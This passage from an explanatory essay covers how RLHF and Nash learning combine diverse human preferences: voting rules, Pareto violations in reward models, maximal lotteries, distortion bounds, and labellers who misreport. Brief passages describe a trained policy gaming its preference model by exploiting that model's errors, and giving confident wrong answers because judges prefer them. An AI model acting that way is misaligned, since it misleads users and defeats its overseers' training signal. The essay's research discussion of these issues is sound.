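| Following one person's judgement | No dictator |
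| Maximising average utility, or the lowest utility | None of the five, but it needs strengths of preference as well as rankings |

Halpern and colleagues report that many developers use the second method, reducing raters' judgments to a majority vote before fitting the reward model. This ranks answers by how many others they beat, which is known as the Copeland rule. In the example with five people, the rule would choose the short answer.

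Violating unanimity is harder to justify than violating independence, which may be the easiest condition for a reward model to give up. The model's purpose is to score new answers using comparisons of other answers, so its ranking of two answers will depend on judgements about different ones anyway.

### Overruling everyone

Borda count always respects unanimity, but a real reward model can't give every answer a free score. It calculates scores from features of the text, so a change that corrects one score alters others. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study linear reward models, which score an answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. They test two properties:

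- **Pareto optimality** is another name for Arrow's unanimity condition.
- **Pairwise majority consistency** applies when some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair. If a linear reward model can produce that ranking, it should.

They prove that Bradley-Terry fitting can violate both, even with everyone's complete ranking. The same is true of a broad family of similar methods.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains how this happens using an example with one rater, who values accuracy ten times as much as friendliness. Answer A is 1 point friendlier than B and equally accurate. Answer C is 0.01 points less friendly than B but 0.01 points more accurate, so the rater prefers C to B.

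If the reward model's total weight is limited, it will put nearly all of it on friendliness, because separating A clearly from B and C improves the fit much more than ordering B and C correctly. It therefore ranks B above C, even though the only rater prefers C. Ordinary training may not limit the weights explicitly, but disagreement between raters has a similar effect. A large gap between two scores fits the data badly when some raters prefer the lower-scoring answer, so training keeps the gaps small.

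More flexible reward models have the same problem. Hollender and Kraiczy construct violations of Pareto optimality for polynomials of any fixed degree and for simple neural networks of any fixed width. They also prove that, under some further assumptions, linear models regain Pareto optimality if the comparisons equally cover every direction in which answers can differ and all the differences are the same size. Even then, majority consistency can fail.

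These proofs show that violations can happen, but not how often. Hollender and Kraiczy acknowledge that large groups of raters are seldom unanimous. They think Pareto optimality matters more when developers train a model on a few written principles, each of which acts as a voter. Without it, a reward model could rank an answer above one that is both more helpful and less harmful.

Ge and colleagues also propose a rule that satisfies both properties. It counts how many others each answer beats by majority vote, then fills the ranking from the top. At each position, it chooses the answer with the most wins among those a linear reward model can put there without contradicting a unanimous preference. This works if a linear reward model could produce each person's ranking, but real people's rankings may not meet this condition.

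*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) drops this assumption by adding a separate correction to each answer's score and keeping the total correction as small as possible. The corrections exist only for answers in the training data, so developers can't use them to score new ones. The researchers therefore also designed a method that reduces the violations that remain when the linear part is used without corrections. On a real dataset, this method produced 16% fewer violations of unanimous and majority preferences than Bradley-Terry fitting.

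### Choosing a rule on purpose

Conitzer and colleagues argue that social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences, should guide how developers use feedback. Their best argument is that training applies some rule for combining preferences whether or not developers choose one, so they should choose one openly. They suggest asking a jury to rank several answers, combining the rankings with an explicit rule, and training the reward model on the result. People could then see the rule and argue about it.

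The main difficulty is that the theory offers many rules and doesn't select one. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Borda count gives 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs starts from the majority preferences and drops the narrowest one when they conflict, so B wins. Developers who adopt social choice theory still need a reason to prefer one of these rules.

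### Maximising average welfare

One such reason is a view about what makes an outcome good for a group. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) argue in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that a single model for people with different preferences should maximise their average reward. In the first example, that means choosing B.

The best-known argument for averaging is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which *The Sign Estimator* (2025) applies to RLHF. Suppose that each person's choices between gambles, and the group's, follow the standard axioms of expected utility. Suppose also that the group treats everyone alike and is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. Then the group must be maximising the sum of its members' utilities.

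The theorem provides no way to compare one person's utility with another's. Multiplying all of Ana's utilities by ten leaves her choices unchanged but gives her ten times the influence on the sum. Ordinary comparisons don't provide the common scale developers would need. Shirali and colleagues likewise find that maximising the average requires extra information about the people giving feedback.

Averaging can also impose large losses on a few people. If 95% of people gained 1 point from A and 5% lost 10, A would raise the average by 0.45 points. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show how to maximise the average while limiting how much any person or group can lose. A strict enough limit would rule out A in this example, but someone has to choose how strict the limit is.

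### Protecting the worst-off

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty et al., 2024) learns a separate reward model from the feedback for each kind of preference, then trains a single language model to maximise the reward of the group that does worst. The best argument for this is that a small group can't outvote everyone else, and the average reward can be high even when that group's reward is low. In one experiment, the trained model produced text that was both positive and concise, which satisfied the majority and the minority. But text can easily be both, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when one group's gain is another's loss.

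When preferences really conflict, this standard lets a small group block a large benefit for everyone else. If everyone started at the same level, it would reject a change that gave 99% of people 5 points and took 0.1 points from the rest.

That assumption raises a further problem because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. In the first example, suppose the majority's scores are 1 for A and 0 for B, and the minority's are −10 and 0. The lowest score is −10 with A and 0 with B, so B is better by this standard. Adding 15 to both of the minority's scores makes them 5 and 15 without changing any comparison, but the lowest score is now 1 with A and 0 with B, so A is better. Such shifts don't change which option has the higher average, since they raise both averages equally. Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by measuring each person's welfare relative to a random choice between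 the options, which makes B better in this example.

### Giving people different models

Developers could also give different groups different answers. In the first example, giving A to the majority and B to the minority is worth 0.7 points more per person than giving everyone B, and everyone gets the answer they prefer. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a group of friends who split up and go to different restaurants.

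One person rarely provides enough feedback to train a reward model just for them. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that learn a few reward components from everyone and estimate how much weight each user gives to each component. A milder alternative is to show every user several answers that reflect different views.

The main drawback of personalisation is that people may hear only what they already believe, so some researchers want to limit it. Personalisation also can't settle decisions that people have to share. A government that adopts one system for the whole country can't give each citizen their preferred version. Separate systems with different goals might also conflict.

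### What no aggregation rule decides

All of these rules depend on who provides the feedback. In the first example, Bradley-Terry fitting switches from A to B once the minority makes up about 32% of raters. Maximising the average switches at about 9%, so if only 8% of raters came from the minority, even a perfect measurement of preference strength would lead to the wrong choice for the population. Conitzer and colleagues suggest selecting raters the way organisers select representative citizens' assemblies, or letting people elect representatives. Someone would still have to decide who belongs to the population, and whether that includes people who are affected by the system but never use it.

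The result also depends on which candidate answers people are given, since they can't vote for a good answer that was left out. Developers usually generate the candidates with a language model, which may produce ten versions of one answer and only one of another. With Borda count, the number of versions can affect which answer wins. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but it requires a definition of how similar two answers are.

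Developers also have to decide what people should vote on. Suppose raters split 70 to 30 over whether a drug dose is safe, and also over whether a joke is offensive. The data look the same, but the question about the dose has a right answer, so it makes sense to treat the disagreement as error and give doctors more weight. For the joke, both groups may be reporting their own reactions accurately. Many people would say that whether a model should reveal a stranger's home address depends more on the stranger's consent than on the raters' preferences.

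## Can preferences guide a model without a reward function?

RLHF gives every answer a score, so its ranking of answers can never go round in a circle. A group's preferences can, even if each member is perfectly consistent. Suppose 100 people rank three answers and always choose the one they ranked higher:

| People | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | A, B, C |
| 40 | B, C, A |
| 25 | C, A, B |
| 5 | A, C, B |

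Suppose people compare three answers, and 60% prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 65% prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce all three results, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. If developers collect equally many comparisons of each pair, the reward model will rank the answers by Borda count, their average win rate. B comes first with 55%, and A and C tie on 47.5%. B's score is only 0.2 points above the others, but a developer who optimised hard against the reward model would get a model that always answers B, although 60% of people prefer A to B.

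### A game between two policies

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed training without scores. They first train a preference model, a neural network that takes a prompt and two answers and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. They then set up a preference game, in which two policies π and π′ answer the same prompt. The payoff to π is

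P(π beats π′) = average of P(y preferred to y′), with y drawn from π and y′ from π′,

and π′ receives 1 minus this. The goal is a policy whose worst result against any rival is as good as possible.

When two policies compete to produce the response people prefer, some policy wins at least half the time against every rival. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, a game in which one player's win is the other's loss has a value, which is a payoff the first player can guarantee and the second can prevent them from exceeding. Both players have the same options here, so the value must be a one-half chance of winning. A policy that guarantees this is a best response to itself, so both players using it is a Nash equilibrium.

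If one answer beats every other head to head, which voting theorists call a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium policy always gives that answer. In the earlier example with a short, a detailed and a padded answer, the short one beats each of the others by 60% to 40%, so Nash learning would choose it, whereas RLHF put the detailed one first.

The cycle has no such winner, so the equilibrium policy has to mix. It plays A with probability 4/9, B with 1/3 and C with 2/9. The table shows how each answer does against this mixture:

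| Answer | Against A (4/9) | Against B (1/3) | Against C (2/9) | Against the mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | 60% | 35% | 50% |
| B | 40% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| C | 65% | 30% | 50% | 50% |

For A, the sum is 4/9 × 50% + 1/3 × 60% + 2/9 × 35% = 50%. Every answer ties, so no rival answer or mixture of answers can win more than half the time.

Voting theorists had studied this solution since the 1960s under the name maximal lotteries. A maximal lottery is a random choice among candidates that does at least as well as any other lottery when majority margins count as payoffs. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, prove that Nash learning approximates maximal lotteries, which they recommend partly because these lotteries satisfy probabilistic versions of the main conditions in Arrow's theorem. Maximal lotteries also handle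 duplicates well. If a language model proposed ten near-identical versions of C, those versions would share C's 2/9 probability, and A and B would keep theirs.

How much this matters depends on how often cycles occur. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward model can represent a group's majority preferences only if they contain no cycle. They also prove that when people's rankings are random, a cycle somewhere becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. The chance of a Condorcet winner also shrinks. With three labellers, it falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of answers, so quadrupling the answers would halve it. The theorem allows some answers to be more popular than others, but only within fixed limits. Real rankings are less random than this. People agree that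 most possible replies to a prompt are bad, and a cycle among bad replies does no harm.

### How the starting model changes the game

As in RLHF, developers usually penalise drift from the starting model π₀. In the game, each player pays for their own drift, so the payoff to π becomes

P(π beats π′) − τ × KL(π, π₀) + τ × KL(π′, π₀),

where τ sets how much drift costs. Munos and colleagues prove that this version has exactly one equilibrium. The equilibrium policy has nearly the same form as the best policy in RLHF: π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(w(y)/τ), where w(y) is the answer's win rate against π itself.

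Suppose the starting model gives A, B and C equally often. With a weak penalty (τ = 0.01), the equilibrium is about 43% A, 35% B and 22% C, close to the maximal lottery. With a stronger one (τ = 0.1), it is about 35%, 40% and 25%, so B becomes the most common answer. This happens because the penalty also keeps the rival close to the starting model, and B does best against a rival that gives all three answers about equally often. A strong penalty therefore gives a result closer to RLHF's ranking, even without a reward model.

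### Learning by self-play

Finding the equilibrium for three answers takes a few lines of algebra. For a language model with astronomically many possible answers, developers need a procedure that improves the policy gradually. Munos and colleagues propose one called Nash-MD, after mirror descent, a standard family of optimisation methods. Each round has three steps, with η as the step size:

1. Blend the current policy with the starting model. The blend gives answer y a probability proportional to π(y)^(1−ητ) × π₀(y)^(ητ).
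2. Estimate each answer's win rate against the blend.
3. Multiply the blend's probability for each answer by exp(η × win rate), then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. This is the next policy.

Without the penalty, the blend is the current policy, and the procedure is plain self-play. Suppose it starts with A, B and C equally likely and η = 10. B has the highest win rate, 53.3%, so the policy moves to 27% A, 45% B and 27% C, and then to 27%, 57% and 16%. B is now so common that A, which beats B, has the highest win rate. A's share grows next, then C's, then B's again, and the policy circles the equilibrium without settling there.

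Training can't update the probability of every possible answer separately, so in practice the current model generates one answer, the blend generates another, and the preference model compares them. Training then makes the first answer more likely if its estimated chance of winning is above one half, after an adjustment for drift. Drawing an answer exactly from the blend is also hard, as *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) points out, so developers use an approximation.

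The duality gap measures how far a policy is from equilibrium:

gap(π) = (best payoff any rival can get against π) − (worst payoff π can get against any rival).

Without the penalty, a policy that always answers B has a gap of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, because a rival can always answer A. The even mixture has a gap of 0.533 − 0.467, or about 0.07, and the equilibrium has a gap of zero. Cai and colleagues call a small gap a formal certificate of approximate alignment. That seems too strong, since the gap only measures whether another policy could win more comparisons according to the preference model. Computing the gap for a language model would also require finding the best rival, which is itself a hard training problem.

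Some algorithms guarantee only average-iterate convergence, meaning the average of all the policies so far approaches the equilibrium. For one form of self-play, the average policy's gap shrinks as 1/√T over T rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. To use the average, a developer would have to store every version of the model and pick one at random for each prompt. Last-iterate convergence means the final model approaches the equilibrium, so the developer can discard the others.

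Nash-MD has this second property. After T rounds, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). With τ = 0.1, guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.01 would take about 80,000 rounds. The proof assumes that training can set each answer's probability independently, but a change to a neural network affects many answers at once. The guarantee is a good reason to prefer this algorithm to plain self-play, but it is little help in predicting how long training will take.

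Cai and colleagues' survey traces how the field developed from there. An earlier method, IPO, trained a policy to beat one fixed opponent, which gives no protection against stronger ones. Later methods let the opponent improve too, first with guarantees for the average of the models produced during training and then with guarantees for the final model. The survey also covers games in which a language model and a reward model move in turn. Zeng and colleagues point out that developers who leave RLHF behind have to solve a problem with two opposing players, which is more delicate than maximising a single objective.

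### Results against RLHF and DPO

Munos and colleagues tested their method on summarizing online posts, with Google's PaLM 2 model as the judge. The best version of Nash-MD beat RLHF 60% of the time, while plain self-play beat it only 49% of the time. They warned that the comparison was not meant to establish which method is better, because RLHF relied on a reward model and the other methods on a preference model, and the two models might differ in quality.

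Most later papers compare their methods with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO adjusts the language model directly, without a reward model, to make preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. It still relies on the Bradley-Terry model. In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, with several methods and used GPT-5-mini as the judge. Their method, MNPO, trains the policy against several of its earlier versions at once. INPO and SPPO are two-player self-play methods. The figures are win rates against a reference model's answers on two sets of test prompts, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, with a correction for length on AlpacaEval 2.

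| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before preference training | 50.2% | 45.0% |
| DPO | 54.4% | 45.6% |
| SPPO | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| INPO | 56.1% | 48.0% |
| MNPO | 57.3% | 52.3% |

All three game-based methods beat DPO on the first test, by 1.6 to 2.9 points. On the second, MNPO leads DPO by almost 7 points, but SPPO scores lower than the model did before preference training.

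Wu and colleagues suggest that MNPO does well because it can accommodate cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Their main experiment can't show this because they took the training preferences from a reward model to save the cost of human labels. A reward model scores each answer separately, so it can't produce a cycle. MNPO's gains in that experiment must have another cause, perhaps the steadier training they expect from a mixture of past opponents.

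INPO had a larger lead in the paper that introduced it, *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024). With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with INPO scored 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 28.3% when trained with a version of DPO that also collected new answers in each round. On Arena-Hard, the scores were 34.7% and 24.2%.

The models were small, and other models judged their answers. The results suggest that self-play can compete with DPO and often does somewhat better, but they don't show that people would notice the difference.

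These papers also don't report that a leading developer has used Nash learning in a released model. Google DeepMind researchers invented the method, and *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Preference Human Feedback* (Munos, Piot and colleagues, 2024) extended it to whole conversations. In a test environment with a known reward, the extended method did as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on that reward. Both papers present research experiments. Wu and colleagues cite InstructGPT, Claude and Gemini as deployed systems produced by RLHF with the Bradley-Terry model.

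### How much welfare can comparisons lose?

Training on comparisons without scores doesn't recover how strongly people feel. In the earlier example where 70% of people gain 1 point from answer A and 30% lose 10, A wins 51% of comparisons. With only those two answers and no penalty, Nash learning always gives A, just as RLHF does.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how bad such mistakes can get. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 1 is perfect. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model, with the difference in utility multiplied by β. A higher β means more consistent choices.

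Some loss is unavoidable if each person gives only one comparison. Suppose β = 5 and 20% of people get a utility of 1 from answer X and 0 from every other answer. The other 80% get 0 from X and 0.1 from every other answer. X has an average utility of 0.2 and each of the others has 0.08, yet every comparison splits almost exactly 50–50, because the 20% choose X nearly every time and the 80% choose it 38% of the time. With many answers, no method can identify X, so any method will probably pick an answer whose average utility is 2.5 times lower.

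Gölz and colleagues prove these bounds for unlimited data:

| Method | No limit on drift from the starting model | With a limit on drift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)) | At least D |
| Nash learning | D | D |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about β when β is large, and at most D² | Can grow exponentially with β |

When β = 5, D is about 2.5 and D² is about 6.4. For large β, D is close to β/2. Nash learning has the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee from one comparison per person. With two or more, a method that uses patterns in each person's choices might do better, which fits the earlier finding that two comparisons can reveal much more than one.

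The proof for Nash learning starts from the fact that the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every permitted rival, including the policy with the highest average utility. If the probability that people choose an option rose in a straight line with its advantage in utility, winning half the time would mean having at least the same average utility. But the Bradley-Terry curve is steepest for small differences and flattens out for large ones, so a policy can win half the time with a lower average utility. How much lower depends on D, the ratio of the curve's slope at zero to its average slope from 0 to 1.

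RLHF does much worse in some cases because its scores depend on which comparisons people made. Suppose again that β = 5. For 97% of people, answer X is worth 0.2, Y is worth 0 and Z is worth 1. For the other 3%, Y is worth 1, and X and Z are worth 0. Y then beats Z in 3.6% of comparisons, while X beats Z in only 3.2%. If nearly all the comparisons involve Z, the reward model will score Y above X, although X would beat Y in 71% of direct comparisons.

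This does no harm if the trained model answers Z. But suppose the starting model almost never produces Z, and the limit on drift stops the trained model from producing it much more often. That effectively leaves X and Y, and RLHF favors Y, even though its average utility is 0.03 and X's is 0.19. In Nash learning, the rival is under the same limit, so the game is effectively between X and Y, and X wins. Gölz and colleagues find that if developers choose the two answers in each pair in a correlated way, RLHF's distortion can exceed any bound that depends only on β.

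These are constructed worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller. The common scale from 0 to 1 also ignores the difficulty of comparing one person's utility with another's. Still, the result gives a reason to use Nash learning even when a group's preferences are consistent and contain no cycles, because Nash learning protects against uneven data. This protection assumes an accurate preference model, and accurately estimating the preference between X and Y requires some comparisons of the two.

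### Which voting properties survive

In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) consider games whose payoff is a function Ψ(t) of the win probability t, rather than t itself, and ask which choices of Ψ preserve which properties.

To select a Condorcet winner whenever one exists, Ψ only needs to give every losing probability a lower payoff than a tie and every winning probability at least as much as a tie. Rough estimates of people's preferences are therefore enough, as long as they get the majority right for each pair.

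A stricter property is that the policy stays inside the Smith set, the smallest group of answers that each beat everything outside the group. In the cycle, this set contains A, B and C, and a fourth answer that lost to all three would be outside it. If Ψ is continuous at one half, the policy is certain to stay inside the Smith set only if Ψ also treats the two sides symmetrically, so that Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½). The win probability and the log-odds both satisfy this condition. Using the log-odds would change the mixture in the cycle only slightly, to 45% A, 33% B and 22% C.

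A learned preference model can give two answers chances of winning that don't add up to 100%. For example, if it gives whichever answer is listed first a 55% chance of winning, each answer gets 55% when listed first, and the two chances add up to 110%. Shi and colleagues note that several preference models in use don't guarantee a total of 100%, so a policy trained with them might give answers from outside the Smith set.

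### Whether the mixture preserves diversity

Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no exact ties, the unpenalised equilibrium mixes answers only when no answer beats all the others, which requires a cycle of preferences. It then mixes at least three answers. In a two-sided dispute, the policy therefore gives the majority's answer every time, even if only 51% of people prefer it. Munos and colleagues hoped that the equilibrium would reflect the diversity of people's preferences better than a single highest-scoring answer, but it does so only when there is such a cycle.

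Shi and colleagues ask whether a different payoff could fix this. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, their target policy gives each answer with probability proportional to exp(score). If 60% of people prefer one of two answers, the policy would give that answer 60% of the time. They prove that no payoff that is a smooth function of the win probability makes this policy the unique equilibrium for every set of preferences. The proof assumes that the payoff rule can't depend on the number of possible answers, a number nobody knows for a language model. Reward-based training has the advantage here because it can reach the target with a modified objective.

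Even in a cycle, the equilibrium doesn't choose answers in proportion to how many people rank them first. In the opening example, 35 people put A first, 40 put B first and 25 put C first, but the equilibrium gives A more often than B. Each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. If B's win rate against C rose from 70% to 75%, the equilibrium would give B less often, 30% of the time instead of 33%, while A would rise to 50%. A would gain because only C beats it, and C would now lose to B more often.

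Mixing also means that two people who ask the same question may get different answers. This is fine for a poem or a restaurant, and perhaps for a political question on which majority preferences form a cycle. It is a defect when people have a claim to equal treatment, as when two tenants ask an official chatbot whether they qualify for the same benefit. The agency could draw one answer at random and give it to everyone, but in such a cycle a majority would prefer some other answer.

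### Winning is not the same as being right

The only objective in the preference game is to give answers the judge prefers. If people prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one 55% of the time, the equilibrium is to always give the wrong answer, with a duality gap of zero. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, RLHF made people more likely to accept wrong answers, which suggests that such cases are not rare when judges are short of time.

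Munos and colleagues suggest that optimising preferences directly could avoid some reward hacking, because there is no learned score to exploit. But the preference model is also a neural network, and a policy can learn to win by exploiting its errors. The equilibrium gives some protection against rival policies, which have to win under the same preference model, but none against mistakes that model makes about every policy, such as a bias towards long answers.

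## Can feedback rules stop people from misreporting their preferences?

Ana, Ben and Cara are choosing how cautious a shared assistant should be, on a scale from 0 (frank) to 1 (very careful). Ana wants 0.2, Ben 0.5 and Cara 0.9. If the developers average the three reports, the assistant ends up at 0.53. Cara can get the 0.9 she wants by reporting 2.0, since (0.2 + 0.5 + 2.0)/3 = 0.9. Restricting reports to the scale reduces how much she gains by exaggerating, but she can still move the setting to 0.57 by reporting 1.0.

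If the developers instead use the median, or middle report, the setting is 0.5. Cara can't move it closer to 0.9, because any report above 0.5 leaves it unchanged and any report below 0.5 lowers it. Ana, who wants a setting below 0.5, can't move it closer to her preference either, and Ben already has the setting he wants. Nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report, so the median is strategyproof.

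With Ana at 0.2 and Ben at 0.5, the median lets Cara get any setting from 0.2 to 0.5 by varying her report. The others' reports fix this menu, and an honest report gets her the best item on it. Wojtowicz and colleagues, adapting an idea from economics, prove that a rule is strategyproof exactly when it gives each person their favourite item from a menu they can't change. Averaging fails this test because, if reports can be any number, Cara's menu includes her favourite setting, 0.9, but an honest report doesn't get it for her.

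The median works here because each person likes a setting less the further it is from their ideal. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. People with other kinds of preferences can sometimes gain by misreporting. Suppose Cara hates half-measures and would rather have a frank assistant at 0.2 than a wavering one at 0.5. She can then get the result she prefers by reporting 0.2, which makes the median 0.2.

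Many choices can't be placed on a line. In the earlier example, three people ranked the answers short, detailed, padded, and two ranked them detailed, padded, short. Borda count, the voting rule that reward fitting follows, picks the detailed answer by 70% to 60%. If one of the three falsely ranks the detailed answer last, it ties with the short one. If two do, the short answer wins.

### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

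The philosopher Allan Gibbard (1973) and the economist Mark Satterthwaite (1975) proved that changing the voting rule can't generally prevent misreporting. Suppose a rule picks one winner from people's rankings, people may rank the options in any order, and at least three options can win. Then either the same person always gets their favourite of those options, or somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking.

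Adding chance helps only a little. Gibbard proved in 1978 that every strategyproof rule that uses chance is a mixture of rules in which one person alone decides and rules that allow only two outcomes. The best-known example is the random ballot, which draws one person's ranking and gives that person their first choice. With the five people above, the short answer would win 60% of the time and the detailed one 40%. People have no reason to misreport, because a ballot matters only if the rule draws it, and an honest ballot then gets its owner their first choice.

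The theorem shows that for every other rule, there is some set of preferences with which somebody would gain by misreporting. It doesn't show that manipulation is common, or that people attempt it. Its assumptions suggest that developers may avoid the problem when preferences are single-peaked, as with the median, or when people vote on two options at a time. Developers can also make people worse off for misreporting, either with payments, which the next section covers, or by collecting feedback that has consequences for the people who give it.

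### Labellers who want to steer the model

Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the theorem to RLHF. In their model, each of k labellers compares n fixed pairs of answers. A labeller's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of its features, with weights that differ between labellers. Honest labellers choose according to the Bradley-Terry model with their true weights, while strategic ones choose as if they had different weights. All labellers care about what the trained model does, and the developers want to maximise the labellers' average reward.

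Suppose answer A has 0.5 units of detail and 0.5 of friendliness, and answer B has 0.75 units of detail and no friendliness. Ana values only detail and Ben values only friendliness, at 1 point per unit. A gives each of them 0.5 points, while B gives Ana 0.75 and Ben nothing, so A has the higher average. But Ana can choose as if she also disliked friendliness, with a weight of −1. This cancels Ben's preference, and the model gives B. A similar misreport works against MaxMin-RLHF, which protects whoever does worst, because it makes Ana seem to be the person A would serve worst.

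A single labeller can do far more damage. Suppose nine of ten labellers gain 1 point from answer A and nothing from B, and the tenth gains nothing from A and 0.01 points from B. B also has footnotes, which nobody cares about. If the tenth labeller chooses as if the footnotes were worth 10 points, B's reported total is 10 and A's is 9, so the model gives B. The labellers' true total gain falls from 9 points to 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a similar example to prove that one strategic labeller can make the learned policy almost arbitrarily bad.

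This trick requires the tenth labeller to claim a much stronger preference than anyone else's, so developers could block it by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size. But Ana's misreport in the previous example would still work after rescaling.

### The price of a strategyproof method

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method can lose at least (k − 1)/k of the achievable welfare in the worst case. If the best policy would give ten labellers an average of 1 point, a strategyproof method might give them 0.1. More comparisons don't help, and the bound gets worse as the number of labellers grows. The proof turns training into an election:

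1. Treat each answer as a candidate and give it a feature of its own, so that labellers can rank the answers in any order.
2. If the training method is strategyproof, so is the election. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, the method must either follow one labeller or always choose from the same two answers.
3. Suppose it follows Ana. She values one answer at 1 and another at 0.99, while the other nine labellers value the first at almost 0 and the second at 1. The method picks the first, for an average of about 0.1. The second would have averaged almost 1.
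4. Suppose instead that it always chooses from the same two answers. Both might be worth almost nothing to everyone.

Gibbard's 1978 theorem extends the result to methods that use chance. Suppose each labeller has a different favourite, but they all share a second choice that they like almost as much. A random ballot, which picks the favourite of one randomly chosen labeller, will never select that second choice, even though it is the best answer for the group.

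The bound describes worst cases, so it doesn't predict how much a strategyproof method would typically lose. But the problem can arise with ordinary preferences, such as when everybody likes a compromise answer but nobody ranks it first.

### A median for each feature

To get around this result, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the choices available to the model and use a method called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes the observed choices most probable.) It has four steps:

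1. Estimate each labeller's weights from that labeller's comparisons alone.
2. Find the range of weights that would also fit those comparisons reasonably well.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across labellers. Do this for every combination of weights within the ranges.
4. Score each policy by its lowest value over all these medians, and choose the policy with the highest score.

The pessimistic part is taking the lowest value, which guards against errors in the estimates. The median stops a labeller from gaining influence by exaggerating. In the footnotes example, nine of the ten labellers give footnotes a weight of zero, so the median is zero whatever weight the tenth claims.

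The guarantee depends on the assumption that the model can set the average level of each feature independently. The best policy then maximizes every feature with a positive median weight and minimizes every feature with a negative one. In effect, people vote on whether each feature should go up or down, and no one can do better by voting dishonestly.

To see what goes wrong without this assumption, suppose three people have these weights:

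| | Detail | Friendliness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 2 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 3 |
| Cara | 4 | 3 |
| Median | 2 | 3 |

If an answer can be both detailed and friendly, the model will make it both, and Ana has no reason to misreport. But if there is room for only one unit of either, the model will choose friendliness, because its median weight is 3 and the median for detail is 2. If Ana reports a weight of 5 for detail, the median for detail rises to 4 and the model chooses detail, which she prefers. Features of real text often conflict in this way, as when a summary can't be both very short and complete.

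Even with the assumption, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because estimation errors can change the sign of a median, which may give a labeller a reason to misreport. The most a labeller can gain shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. The comparisons also have to cover every policy that training might produce, because a misreport could push the model towards any of them. Most guarantees for this kind of learning need good coverage only of the best policy.

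If k labellers each make n comparisons and report honestly, the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most roughly √(d/k) + k√(d/n), ignoring constants and a coverage factor. The second term comes from estimation errors. To keep it from growing when the number of labellers doubles, each labeller has to make four times as many comparisons.

The first term comes from using medians instead of averages, and the proof relies on the median getting closer to the average as more labellers join. This happens if people's weights are spread symmetrically around the average, but not in the earlier example where 70% of people gain 1 point from an answer and 30% lose 10. There, the median is a gain of 1 point and the average is a loss of 2.3, however many people take part.

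### When people have to live with their own choices

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) considers people who are affected by what the assistant does, unlike RLHF labellers, who aren't affected by the answers they pick. One assistant serves several people, its principals, who have different reward functions. Each of them demonstrates how they like things done, and the assistant then tries to maximise the sum of their rewards. An ordinary assistance game has only one principal. Here the assistant weighs each person's rewards against the others', which gives each of them a reason to exaggerate their preferences.

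Exaggerating can also be easy. One common form of IRL chooses a reward function that makes the assistant's expected feature totals match the average of the demonstrations. If there are N people, a strategic person should therefore aim for a demonstration whose features are as close as possible to

N × (the features they want from the assistant) − (the sum of everyone else's).

This is how Cara arrived at her report of 2.0 (3 × 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.5). Fickinger and colleagues show that a computer can quickly find the best demonstration of this kind, so the assistant can't rely on the calculation being too hard.

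Now suppose three colleagues cook their own lunches while an assistant watches, and the assistant later makes one dish for all of them. Anyone who cooks a dish they dislike to influence the assistant has to eat it. Each person maximises

β × (reward from their own demonstration) + (expected reward from what the assistant does),

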